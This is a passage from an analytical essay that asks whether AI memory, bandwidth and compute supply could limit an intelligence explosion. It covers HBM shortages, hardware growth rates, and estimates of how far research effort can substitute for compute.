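The last option is to keep the whole model in on-chip memory. Groq and Cerebras sell accelerators built this way, and *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with ordinary GPUs. On individual operations, Groq's chips were up to 300 times as fast as an H100. This advantage appeared mainly at small scale, because on-chip memory takes up so much area. The platforms in the comparison need from 2 to 576 accelerators to run a model with 70 billion parameters, and results have to travel between them. In a calculation for a single user with a long context, Groq is among the best options if communication takes no time, but not if it takes a realistic amount of time.

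Golden and colleagues report other drawbacks. For the same computing power, Groq's chips need about nine times the silicon area of an H100. Cerebras uses an entire silicon wafer as one chip, which avoids much of the communication between chips and keeps its area close to the H100's. But its machines draw more power than GPUs when idle, so they are only worthwhile if they stay busy. Preparing a program can also take up to 5,000 times as long on the newer accelerators as on a GPU, which would slow down researchers who keep changing the model.

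Developers don't always use the memory-saving techniques they know about. Patel and colleagues say that with each new generation of HBM, developers move to larger models and longer contexts and relax these techniques until memory is full again. They conclude that memory is always the next bottleneck. But if developers relax the techniques whenever memory is plentiful, full memory is weak evidence that progress would stop without more of it. Some of the shortage exists because developers choose to use more memory instead of more engineering effort, and an AI workforce with effort to spare could choose differently.

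### Very fast systems and the speed of light

More hardware can't remove the delay caused by distance. In *How fast can a serial computer be?*, Demmel imagines a computer that fetches a trillion items per second from memory, one after another. Light travels only 0.3 millimetres in a trillionth of a second, so all the memory has to be within that distance of the processor. If a terabyte of memory lies flat in a square 0.3 millimetres across, each byte gets a space about 3 ångströms wide, the size of a small atom. Counting the time the request takes to reach the memory, as well as the data's return, would halve the distance.

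Stacking the memory in three dimensions gives each byte more room. In a cube 0.3 millimetres across, each byte gets a space about 30 nanometres wide, which is larger than an atom. Demmel's limit also applies only if each fetch has to wait for the one before. Today's accelerators read trillions of bytes a second from memory much further away because they request large amounts in parallel.

The same limit would affect communication between fast minds. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong post, points out that for a mind thinking a million times faster than a person, light would travel only 300 metres in what felt like a second. Such a mind could talk with others in the same building, but a reply from another continent would seem to take days. A large population of these minds would find it hard to work as one research team unless they all ran close together.

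AI systems are nowhere near that regime. The model in the earlier example takes at least 3 milliseconds per token, and light travels about 900 kilometres in that time. A message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond, long enough for light to travel 300 metres, although the chips may be only a metre or two apart. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from circuits, switches and software, and engineers can still shorten it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut may be the most that is possible without a fundamentally different technology.

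## Whether memory and storage are growing more slowly than demand

Whether memory is falling behind depends on what it is compared with. On a single chip, memory lagged behind arithmetic for most of the past two decades. Across all the AI chips in the world, total memory has roughly kept pace with total arithmetic since the end of 2023. In 2026, buyers wanted far more memory than factories could make.

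### Memory and arithmetic on a single chip

Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI hardware found that arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years, memory capacity every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, according to a summary by ALLPCB, an electronics supplier. At those rates, a chip's arithmetic speed would grow about twentyfold in ten years, while its memory capacity and bandwidth would each grow less than sixfold.

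The pattern is less steady in more recent chips. From the H100 to its successor, the B200, bandwidth grew slightly faster than arithmetic speed, so the number of multiplications a chip can do per byte fetched fell from 299 to 281. In the next step, arithmetic speed grew faster than bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB300 chips has 50% more arithmetic speed and 54% more memory than a rack of GB200s, but the same bandwidth.

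These ratios limit the speed of a single model more than the amount of AI work the world can do, because buyers can add chips. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew 2.5-fold a year.

### Totals for the whole world

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the best-known attempt to count the world's information equipment. It covers 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks, between 1986 and 2007. General-purpose computing grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and stored information by 23%. Over the whole period, computing grew about 15,000-fold and storage around a hundredfold.

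Computing therefore outgrew total storage for two decades without slowing to storage's pace. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the apparent lag comes from counting analogue media, such as videotape, in the starting total. Analogue media held about 99% of stored information in 1986, but by 2007, 94% was digital. Digital storage alone grew roughly ten-thousandfold, not far behind computing.

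Epoch AI has built a similar count for AI chips from the sales of the five largest designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei), multiplying each quarter's shipments of each type of chip by its bandwidth. The chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second. That total has grown 4.1-fold a year, or between 4.0- and 4.5-fold depending on which variants of each chip customers bought. On these figures, bandwidth has grown faster than total AI computing capacity, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's series. *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses 3.4.

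That conclusion doesn't survive a check on matching dates. Most of the chips in the 2022 sales data are A100s, and an A100 has about 60% of an H100's bandwidth but only 32% of its compute. Multiplying Epoch AI's chip counts by the bandwidths on manufacturers' data sheets gives these approximate running totals:

| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (millions of H100 equivalents) | 0.28 | 1.57 | ×5.6 |
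| Bandwidth (millions of terabytes a second) | 1.7 | 6.6 | ×3.8 |

Compute therefore grew faster than bandwidth during 2023. The chips of 2022 had about 6 terabytes a second of bandwidth for each H100's worth of compute, so later chips would have to average more than that for bandwidth to have outgrown compute since then. The H200 has 4.8 and the B200 about 3.5. The H20, a chip for the Chinese market, exceeds 6 because it has very little compute and more bandwidth than an H100. But Nvidia sold about 960,000 of them in 2024, too few to raise the average back to 6.

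The two published rates probably differ because they treat the start of the period differently. A running total that begins with the chips of 2022 starts close to zero, so it grows very fast at first regardless of how fast the industry is growing. If the later figure describes the end of 2025, total memory bandwidth grew about 3.3-fold a year from the end of 2023, from 6.6 million to 70 million terabytes a second. Total compute grew at a similar rate, tripling in 2025.

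Growth in compute has also slowed. The compute in each quarter's new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth in the running total slows later than growth in the quarterly additions, because the total still reflects earlier surges. If the additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

### Capacity for agentic work

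Bandwidth and compute each measure only part of how much work a chip can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a combined measure, the Inference Performance Index (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents are doing long tasks. In the standard task, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity, bandwidth, the links between chips and whether the chip can calculate with low-precision numbers.

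Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

The 4.6 figure is higher than the 4.1 for bandwidth, but this doesn't show that memory is speeding up. The index rates a GB300 at eight times an H200, although the GB300 has only twice the memory and 1.7 times the bandwidth. Part of the difference comes from how the chips are connected. Suppose a model has 500 gigabytes of parameters and each 262,000-token context needs about 9 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s can hold the model and 68 contexts, or between eight and nine per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s still needs only one copy of the model, so it can hold about 2,200 contexts, or about 30 per chip. Doubling the memory per chip and sharing the model across more chips together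 raise the number of contexts per chip about 3.6-fold.

The 4.6-fold growth shows that the industry is getting more agentic work from each byte of memory, partly through better hardware design. This counts against the idea that AI work can grow only as fast as memory does, but some of the gain won't repeat. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the total should slow. *Совокупная мощность* also reports that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should improve each chip about 2.2-fold. Also, the index is calculated from specifications, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

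The table collects the growth rates. The figures for single chips convert doubling times into yearly rates.

| What grew | Period | Yearly growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity | 1986–2007 | ×1.58 | Hilbert and López |
| World telecommunication, two-way | 1986–2007 | ×1.28 | Hilbert and López |
| World stored information | 1986–2007 | ×1.23 | Hilbert and López |
| Arithmetic speed of one AI chip | about 2010–2023 | ×1.35 | Epoch AI, via ALLPCB |
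| Memory capacity of one AI chip | about 2010–2023 | ×1.19 | Epoch AI, via ALLPCB |
| Bandwidth of one AI chip | about 2010–2023 | ×1.18 | Epoch AI, via ALLPCB |
| Total bandwidth of AI chips | since 2022 | ×4.1 | Epoch AI |
| Total compute of AI chips | since 2022 | ×3.3 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of each quarter's new chips | since 2024 | ×2.5 | Epoch AI |
| Total 8-bit compute | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | ×2.6 | Li |
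| Total capacity for agentic work | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | ×4.6 | Li |
| Tokens processed by AI providers | year to spring 2026 | about ×10 | Epoch AI |

### Tokens supplied and tokens wanted

The last row is the reason to think supply is too slow. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Like Erdil's formula, the estimate counts only the slower of arithmetic and data movement at each stage. Emberson and Sevilla then adjust the result to match 111 real test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth.

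The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes anything.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Possible output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Emberson and Sevilla give rough estimates of demand. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, probably counting both tokens read and tokens written. If eight were read for every one written, about 130 million were written each second. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as engineers at Meta or Apple, their combined demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second.

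For short requests, supply still far exceeded demand at the end of 2025. With demand growing tenfold a year and hardware capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, demand would catch up with a supply of 20 billion tokens a second in about 18 months if it started at 4 billion, and in a little over four years if it started at 200 million. For the longest requests, the high estimate of demand was already eight times supply, and automated research would probably involve long requests.

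The tenfold growth, however, is in tokens that providers actually processed, so they have already served it on hardware that grew about 3.4-fold. They may have had idle chips at the start or moved users to smaller models, and they certainly improved their software. In Tadepalli's price series, the savings from better software were about 3.2-fold a year. Multiplied by the 3.4-fold hardware growth, that gives about elevenfold. The close match is partly luck, since a token from a small model isn't the same product as a token from a large one, but it suggests that software savings of the size already measured could account for most of the gap between token growth and hardware growth.

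### The memory shortage of 2026

AI companies showed signs in 2026 of a general shortage of computing capacity, of which memory is one part. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

The evidence for memory is more direct. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026. Prices for ordinary memory rose as well. In January 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 55% to 60% in a single quarter.

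HBM also accounts for a growing share of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%, so the rise looks real. If every component's cost could be at its extreme, the ranges widen to 42% to 62% and 54% to 73%, which overlap. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon but excludes the servers, networks and storage around them.

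Memory's share of costs can rise because memory gets more expensive or because each chip has more of it. The evidence suggests that the 2025 rise was mostly due to chips having more memory, and that the large price rises came afterwards. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion that year, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. This implies that HBM spending grew from very roughly $12 billion to $32 billion, or about 2.7-fold, which matches the growth in new AI compute that year.

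Epoch AI says that HBM, advanced logic chips and the packaging that joins them have all been in short supply since 2023, and it expects advanced logic chips to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. If logic chips run short before memory does, there will be none to attach the extra memory to.

*Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand by 2027* cites analysts who expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand for HBM by the end of that year. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix makes more than half of the world's HBM, expects the shortage to last until 2030. The article also reports that manufacturers need to raise output by 12% a year and will probably manage 7.5%. Those percentages presumably refer to memory of all kinds, because two years of growth at 12% instead of 7.5% would add less than 9% to output, far too little to close a 40% gap.

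### Why a shortage doesn't set a growth rate

A shortage means that buyers want more than sellers have at the current price. It can occur whether supply and demand are growing quickly or slowly. Suppose two industries start the year with supply equal to demand. In the first, supply quadruples and demand grows sixfold, so supply meets 67% of demand at the end of the year. In the second, supply grows by 5% and demand by 10%, so supply meets 95% of demand. The first industry has a much worse shortage even though its supply grew much faster.

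The forecast for 2027 looks less alarming in those terms. If supply is 60% of demand, it has to grow by two-thirds to reach that level of demand. That takes about five months if supply grows 3.3-fold a year, and nearly seven if it grows 2.5-fold. Demand will have grown by then, but buyers would still get a given amount of memory only some months later than they wanted it. A delay of that length hurts an AI company but does little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

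Demand also depends on price. If buyers purchase 1% less for every 1% rise in price, a price increase of two-thirds would remove a 40% shortfall even if no more chips were made. Some uses of AI would then stop. AI research would continue if the companies doing it could pay the higher price, and a company that expects its own AI to improve rapidly would probably outbid someone generating videos.

Shortages also inflate orders, and stockpiled memory counts as demand even though it isn't being used. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to buyers outside the four main chip designers or into stock. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls.

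The supply of HBM may not keep tripling. Manufacturers have been switching production from ordinary memory to HBM, and AI chips already use more than 90% of HBM output, so further growth needs new factories or further cuts to the memory made for phones and laptops. Measures of the shortage don't show how fast those factories can be built.

### A million AI researchers

Growth rates say little about whether a ceiling is near. For that, it helps to work out how much memory an automated research workforce would take up. Suppose a million AI researchers work at the same moment, on these assumptions:

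- Each runs on a model like Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters at half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes.
- Its context takes about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. Both figures come from Epoch AI.
- The models run on racks of GB300s with 20.7 terabytes of HBM each. Every rack holds one copy of the model, and all the researchers on the rack share it.
- Nothing else uses that memory, so the estimate leaves out training and experiments.

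The total HBM in all AI chips can be roughly estimated from their bandwidth, so the comparison doesn't need a published total. Recent AI chips take 22.5 to 36 milliseconds to read their whole memory once. Multiplying those times by the combined bandwidth of all AI chips, 70 million terabytes a second, gives 1.6 to 2.5 million terabytes. The table uses 2 million. As a check, the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 hold about 0.8 million terabytes in total.

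| Context of each researcher | All contexts (terabytes) | Racks | Copies of the model (terabytes) | Share of all HBM shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 280 | 14 | 7 | 0.01% |
| 128,000 tokens | 4,480 | 222 | 111 | 0.2% |
| 1 million tokens | 35,000 | 1,733 | 867 | 1.8% |

A million AI researchers would fit in a very small fraction of existing memory. In every case, their contexts use far more memory than the model, so doubling the number of researchers nearly doubles the total. Much shorter contexts would save more memory than a much smaller model.

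Kimi K2.6 is surely not good enough to replace AI researchers, and a model that could replace them might be larger. If the parameters and each context took up ten times as much memory, a million copies would need about 3% of all HBM with contexts of 128,000 tokens, and about 23% with contexts of a million tokens. Needing 23% would be a serious constraint, since no company owns a quarter of the world's AI memory.

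The racks' token output is a tighter limit than their memory capacity. A million AI researchers would write 35 million tokens a second if each wrote 35, the slowest speed that Emberson and Sevilla think users accept. That is 0.2% of what the GB200 and GB300 racks could produce with short requests and 7% of what they could produce with the longest. The 7% is probably too high, because it assumes that the model rereads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. An agent that keeps its context in memory avoids most of that rereading.

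Even on the 7% figure, those racks could run about 14 million researchers of this kind. If the workforce started at a million and grew tenfold a year, while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold a year and software stayed the same, it would use up all the racks in about two and a half years. If it grew a hundredfold a year, it would take about nine months. With tenfold growth, a company with a tenth of the racks would run out in about four months.

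These numbers support the view that HBM would start to limit an intelligence explosion after a large initial expansion. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so a single company could add many times that number of AI researchers before it ran short of HBM.

Agents also need ordinary memory for the programs they run. At 16 gigabytes each, a million agents would need 16,000 terabytes, or about 16,000 servers with a terabyte each. That is more memory than their contexts would take up at 128,000 tokens each, although ordinary memory is much cheaper.

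### Disks and flash drives

Disk capacity grew roughly 21% a year from the 750-gigabyte disk of 2006 to the 30-terabyte disks of the mid-2020s, while reading speed grew less than 8% a year. Both rates are far below the growth of AI compute.

The number of disks sold partly makes up for this. In the quarter ending around the start of October 2025, the two largest makers reported shipping about 180 exabytes (Seagate) and 200 exabytes (Western Digital), where an exabyte is a million terabytes. Their combined total was roughly 25% higher than a year earlier. At that quarterly volume, they ship about 1,500 exabytes a year, several hundred times the capacity of all the HBM in AI chips.

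AI research needs little disk storage. The 20 trillion tokens of text for a large training run fit on three 30-terabyte disks. If a million AI researchers each write 35 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, they produce about 12 terabytes a day, enough to fill about 150 of these disks in a year.

Other records take up much more space. Some developers save the stored context so that a model can resume a task without rereading everything. This context takes 35 kilobytes per token, compared with four bytes for the text, so saving all of it would take about 39 exabytes a year. If each researcher also saved 100 gigabytes of experimental results a day, that would add another 37 exabytes. Together, these would equal about 5% of yearly disk shipments. Deleting old files would reduce the total, and developers don't have to keep the stored context because a model can rebuild it from the text.

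Research that relies on video or detailed simulations could need far more than this. Flash is also scarcer than disk, because the three companies that make HBM are also among the largest flash makers and have to choose where to invest. In January 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for flash would rise by 33% to 38% in a quarter. Developers use flash where disks are too slow, such as for loading a model onto many servers, so high prices would make some of that work more expensive. Storage would have to be hundreds of times scarcer, though, to limit text-based research.

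## How far research effort can replace hardware

An AI workforce could fit easily into existing memory and still run short of hardware, because the experiments that test its ideas use the same chips. The argument for a memory cap assumes that more research effort can't make up for that shortage. How far research effort can replace hardware depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them.

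If the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, the production function used earlier limits output on fixed hardware to

2^(σ/(1 − σ))

whenever σ is below 1. At 1 or above there is no limit. The table shows output as research effort grows and hardware stays the same.

| σ | Effort ×2 | Effort ×10 | Effort ×1,000 | Effort ×1,000,000 | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
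| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

The ceiling on output is sixteenfold at σ = 0.8 and disappears at σ = 1. Yet doubling research effort gives nearly the same output in every row, so economists would need data in which the ratio of effort to hardware changes enormously to measure σ precisely enough to forecast an explosion.

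The ceilings also depend on the weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute takes up about two-thirds of a leading AI company's research spending. With a weight of two-thirds on hardware, the ceilings for the first three rows fall to 1.5, about 5 and about 38.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate of σ for AI research. Their model resembles the software-only model described earlier, except that research effort now combines labour with compute for experiments. Once AI can do all the labour, the condition for explosive growth on fixed hardware depends on σ:

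| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| below 1 | φ > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here φ is the effect of past ideas on finding new ones, λ is the return to more research effort, and γ is the weight on compute. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 implausible because it would let human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI.

In the earlier example, φ was 0.5 and λ was 0.6. Their sum is 1.1, so growth is explosive if σ is above 1. At σ = 1 with equal weights, the sum in the middle condition is only 0.8, so growth slows down even though research output has no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill make the same correction to their estimates of r, the return to software research. Putting two-thirds of the weight on compute cuts every estimate to a third of its value, so the figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

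To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu look at how companies respond to prices. They assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do, which implies

ln(compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Suppose compute becomes a hundred times cheaper while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, companies use ten times as much compute per worker, and their spending on compute per worker falls to a tenth. If σ is 2, they use ten thousand times as much compute per worker and spend a hundred times as much on it. If compute's share of spending grows as compute gets cheaper, that therefore suggests σ is above 1.

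The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. In this first version, σ is 2.58, so research effort could replace compute very well.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computing power gets cheaper every year, but models grow faster than its price falls. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper but a full-size experiment needs a thousand times as many operations, the experiment costs a hundred times more. Companies still spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute even though these experiments are getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.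 A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeat both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data or method | σ with compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
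| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 325-fold. The estimate's standard error is about 0.12, so the true value could also be 1 or slightly more.

Neither main estimate deserves much confidence. The regressions use 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years listed add up to only 25. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

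That assumption especially weakens the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts the same training-compute series on both sides of the equation, so the close statistical fit doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. When they allow for errors in the data, the standard error rises to about 0.42, so σ could be around 0.7 and the ceiling fivefold.

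Still, if the first version described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. Both versions may be wrong, but the contrast between them shows the need to investigate whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, since how far research effort can replace hardware depends on that.

### The case for a high ceiling

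Tom Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that σ is probably higher in AI research than in other industries. Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit software progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times its present speed. Davidson objects that these estimates typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

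He is right that this makes them weak evidence, as the first column of the σ table shows. His objection removes one reason to expect a low ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect a high one. σ might also fall as research effort grows. If it does, even a good estimate from present conditions would overstate how far research effort can replace hardware.

Davidson also notes that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that businesses can't make good use of an influx of workers at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the larger workforce. The usual long-run model of the economy has σ = 1. A company with millions of fast AI researchers might reorganise its research in days or weeks, so the higher long-run estimates could soon apply.

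A sceptic can reply that finding new research methods is itself research and needs experiments. If those experiments take months, faster thinking won't shorten them to days. Ho and Whitfill's figures also imply that σ = 1 isn't enough for an explosion.

His most important point, which he also made with Eth, is that better software lets experiments run on less compute. It also multiplies the number of AI researchers, so research labour and experiments grow together and neither holds back the other. In Whitfill and Wu's model, growth is then explosive whenever φ + λ is above 1, whatever the value of σ. So a low σ blocks an explosion only if the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall along with the compute needed per researcher.

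Eth and Davidson concede that research effort might not replace hardware if useful experiments have to use models nearly as capable as the best ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Consistent with this, Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to innovations that work better at larger scale.

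Davidson replies that this argument implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it didn't. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. Sceptics can answer that the research workforce also grew enormously and may have made up for the lost experiments. That answer works if σ is about 0.8 but not if it is zero, because extra researchers would then have been no help. The continued progress is therefore evidence against taking Whitfill and Wu's second estimate literally.

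*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that past innovations may have favoured large scale because researchers expected larger training runs and looked for methods that would work on them. If they expected no more compute, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. The paper also considers an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute.

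Economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. A better researcher may need fewer experiments because more of them succeed. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If that is right, the maximum speedup on fixed hardware must be above sixfold, and with equal weights σ must be above 0.72. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they do concern the effect of better researchers rather than more of them.

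Davidson thinks a ceiling below tenfold is implausible and one below thirtyfold almost as implausible, so he estimates that σ is between 0.83 and 1. He imagines what unlimited superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips, such as optimising every part of the software and inventing better algorithms. He admits that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling, and nobody can test his claim at present.

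A thousand times the research effort raises output about 10-fold at the bottom of his range and 32-fold at the top. With 100,000 times the effort, output rises about 20-fold at the bottom and 316-fold at the top. He therefore expects hardware to matter little early in an explosion and possibly a great deal later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

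### Whether present feedback loops sustain themselves

Cunningham and colleagues ask, without estimating σ, how much each improvement in AI currently helps produce the next, and whether that would be enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one scale.

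They estimate from past models that one more ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

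The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain.

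Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. These figures also cover only people's own work, whereas research effort includes compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, quadrupling labour productivity raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

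But the threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which includes improvements made after the main training run. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Their calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for showing that the loop is too weak.

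The return is also rising. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so AI labour was a very small part of research when the year began. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If better choices reduce the number of experiments needed, such progress would let research effort replace some hardware.

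In a less encouraging test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a labour cost of about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, and better agents might level off later. Even so, experiments on a model that small are cheap, so the agents seem to have been limited by a lack of good ideas rather than by hardware.

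### How companies divide their compute

Most research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a released model. Studies of Chinese companies and of the open OLMo 3 models found similar proportions. Whitfill and Wu's data are based on a very different assumption, that research uses a third as much compute as training. The difference is probably due to a different definition of research and training.

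The 90% figure can support either side. Companies wouldn't devote nine-tenths of their compute to experiments if clever researchers could easily do without them. But that large share also leaves a lot of room for choosing better experiments. If AI researchers could learn as much from half the compute, they could double the number of useful experiments, whereas cancelling every final training run would increase the compute available for experiments by only about 11%.

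All this evidence comes from companies whose hardware was growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Companies growing that fast have little reason to find out how much progress they could make without more chips.

Slower growth in AI companies' compute may later provide evidence about σ. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples, would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. If software progress then slowed as well, that would be evidence that σ is low, meaning research effort is a poor substitute for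 hardware.

Experiments could give an answer sooner. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But with equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling only the researchers would raise output by 33% if σ were 0.5 and by 41% if it were 1. Few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about a larger change, such as having a tenth of the usual compute, would be more informative.

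### From compute to memory

These studies measure compute, not memory. Whitfill and Wu use the rental price of arithmetic operations, and Cunningham and colleagues relate capability to the number of operations in training. Nobody seems to have estimated σ for memory capacity or bandwidth.

If every chip had the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed, an estimate of σ for one would also hold for the other, because companies buy them together. But arithmetic speed per chip has grown faster than bandwidth. Suppose the price of an operation falls a hundredfold while the price of bandwidth falls tenfold, and companies end up with 1,000 times as much arithmetic per worker and 100 times as much bandwidth. Whitfill and Wu's first method would then give two values of σ for the same chip purchases, 1.5 for arithmetic and 2 for bandwidth.

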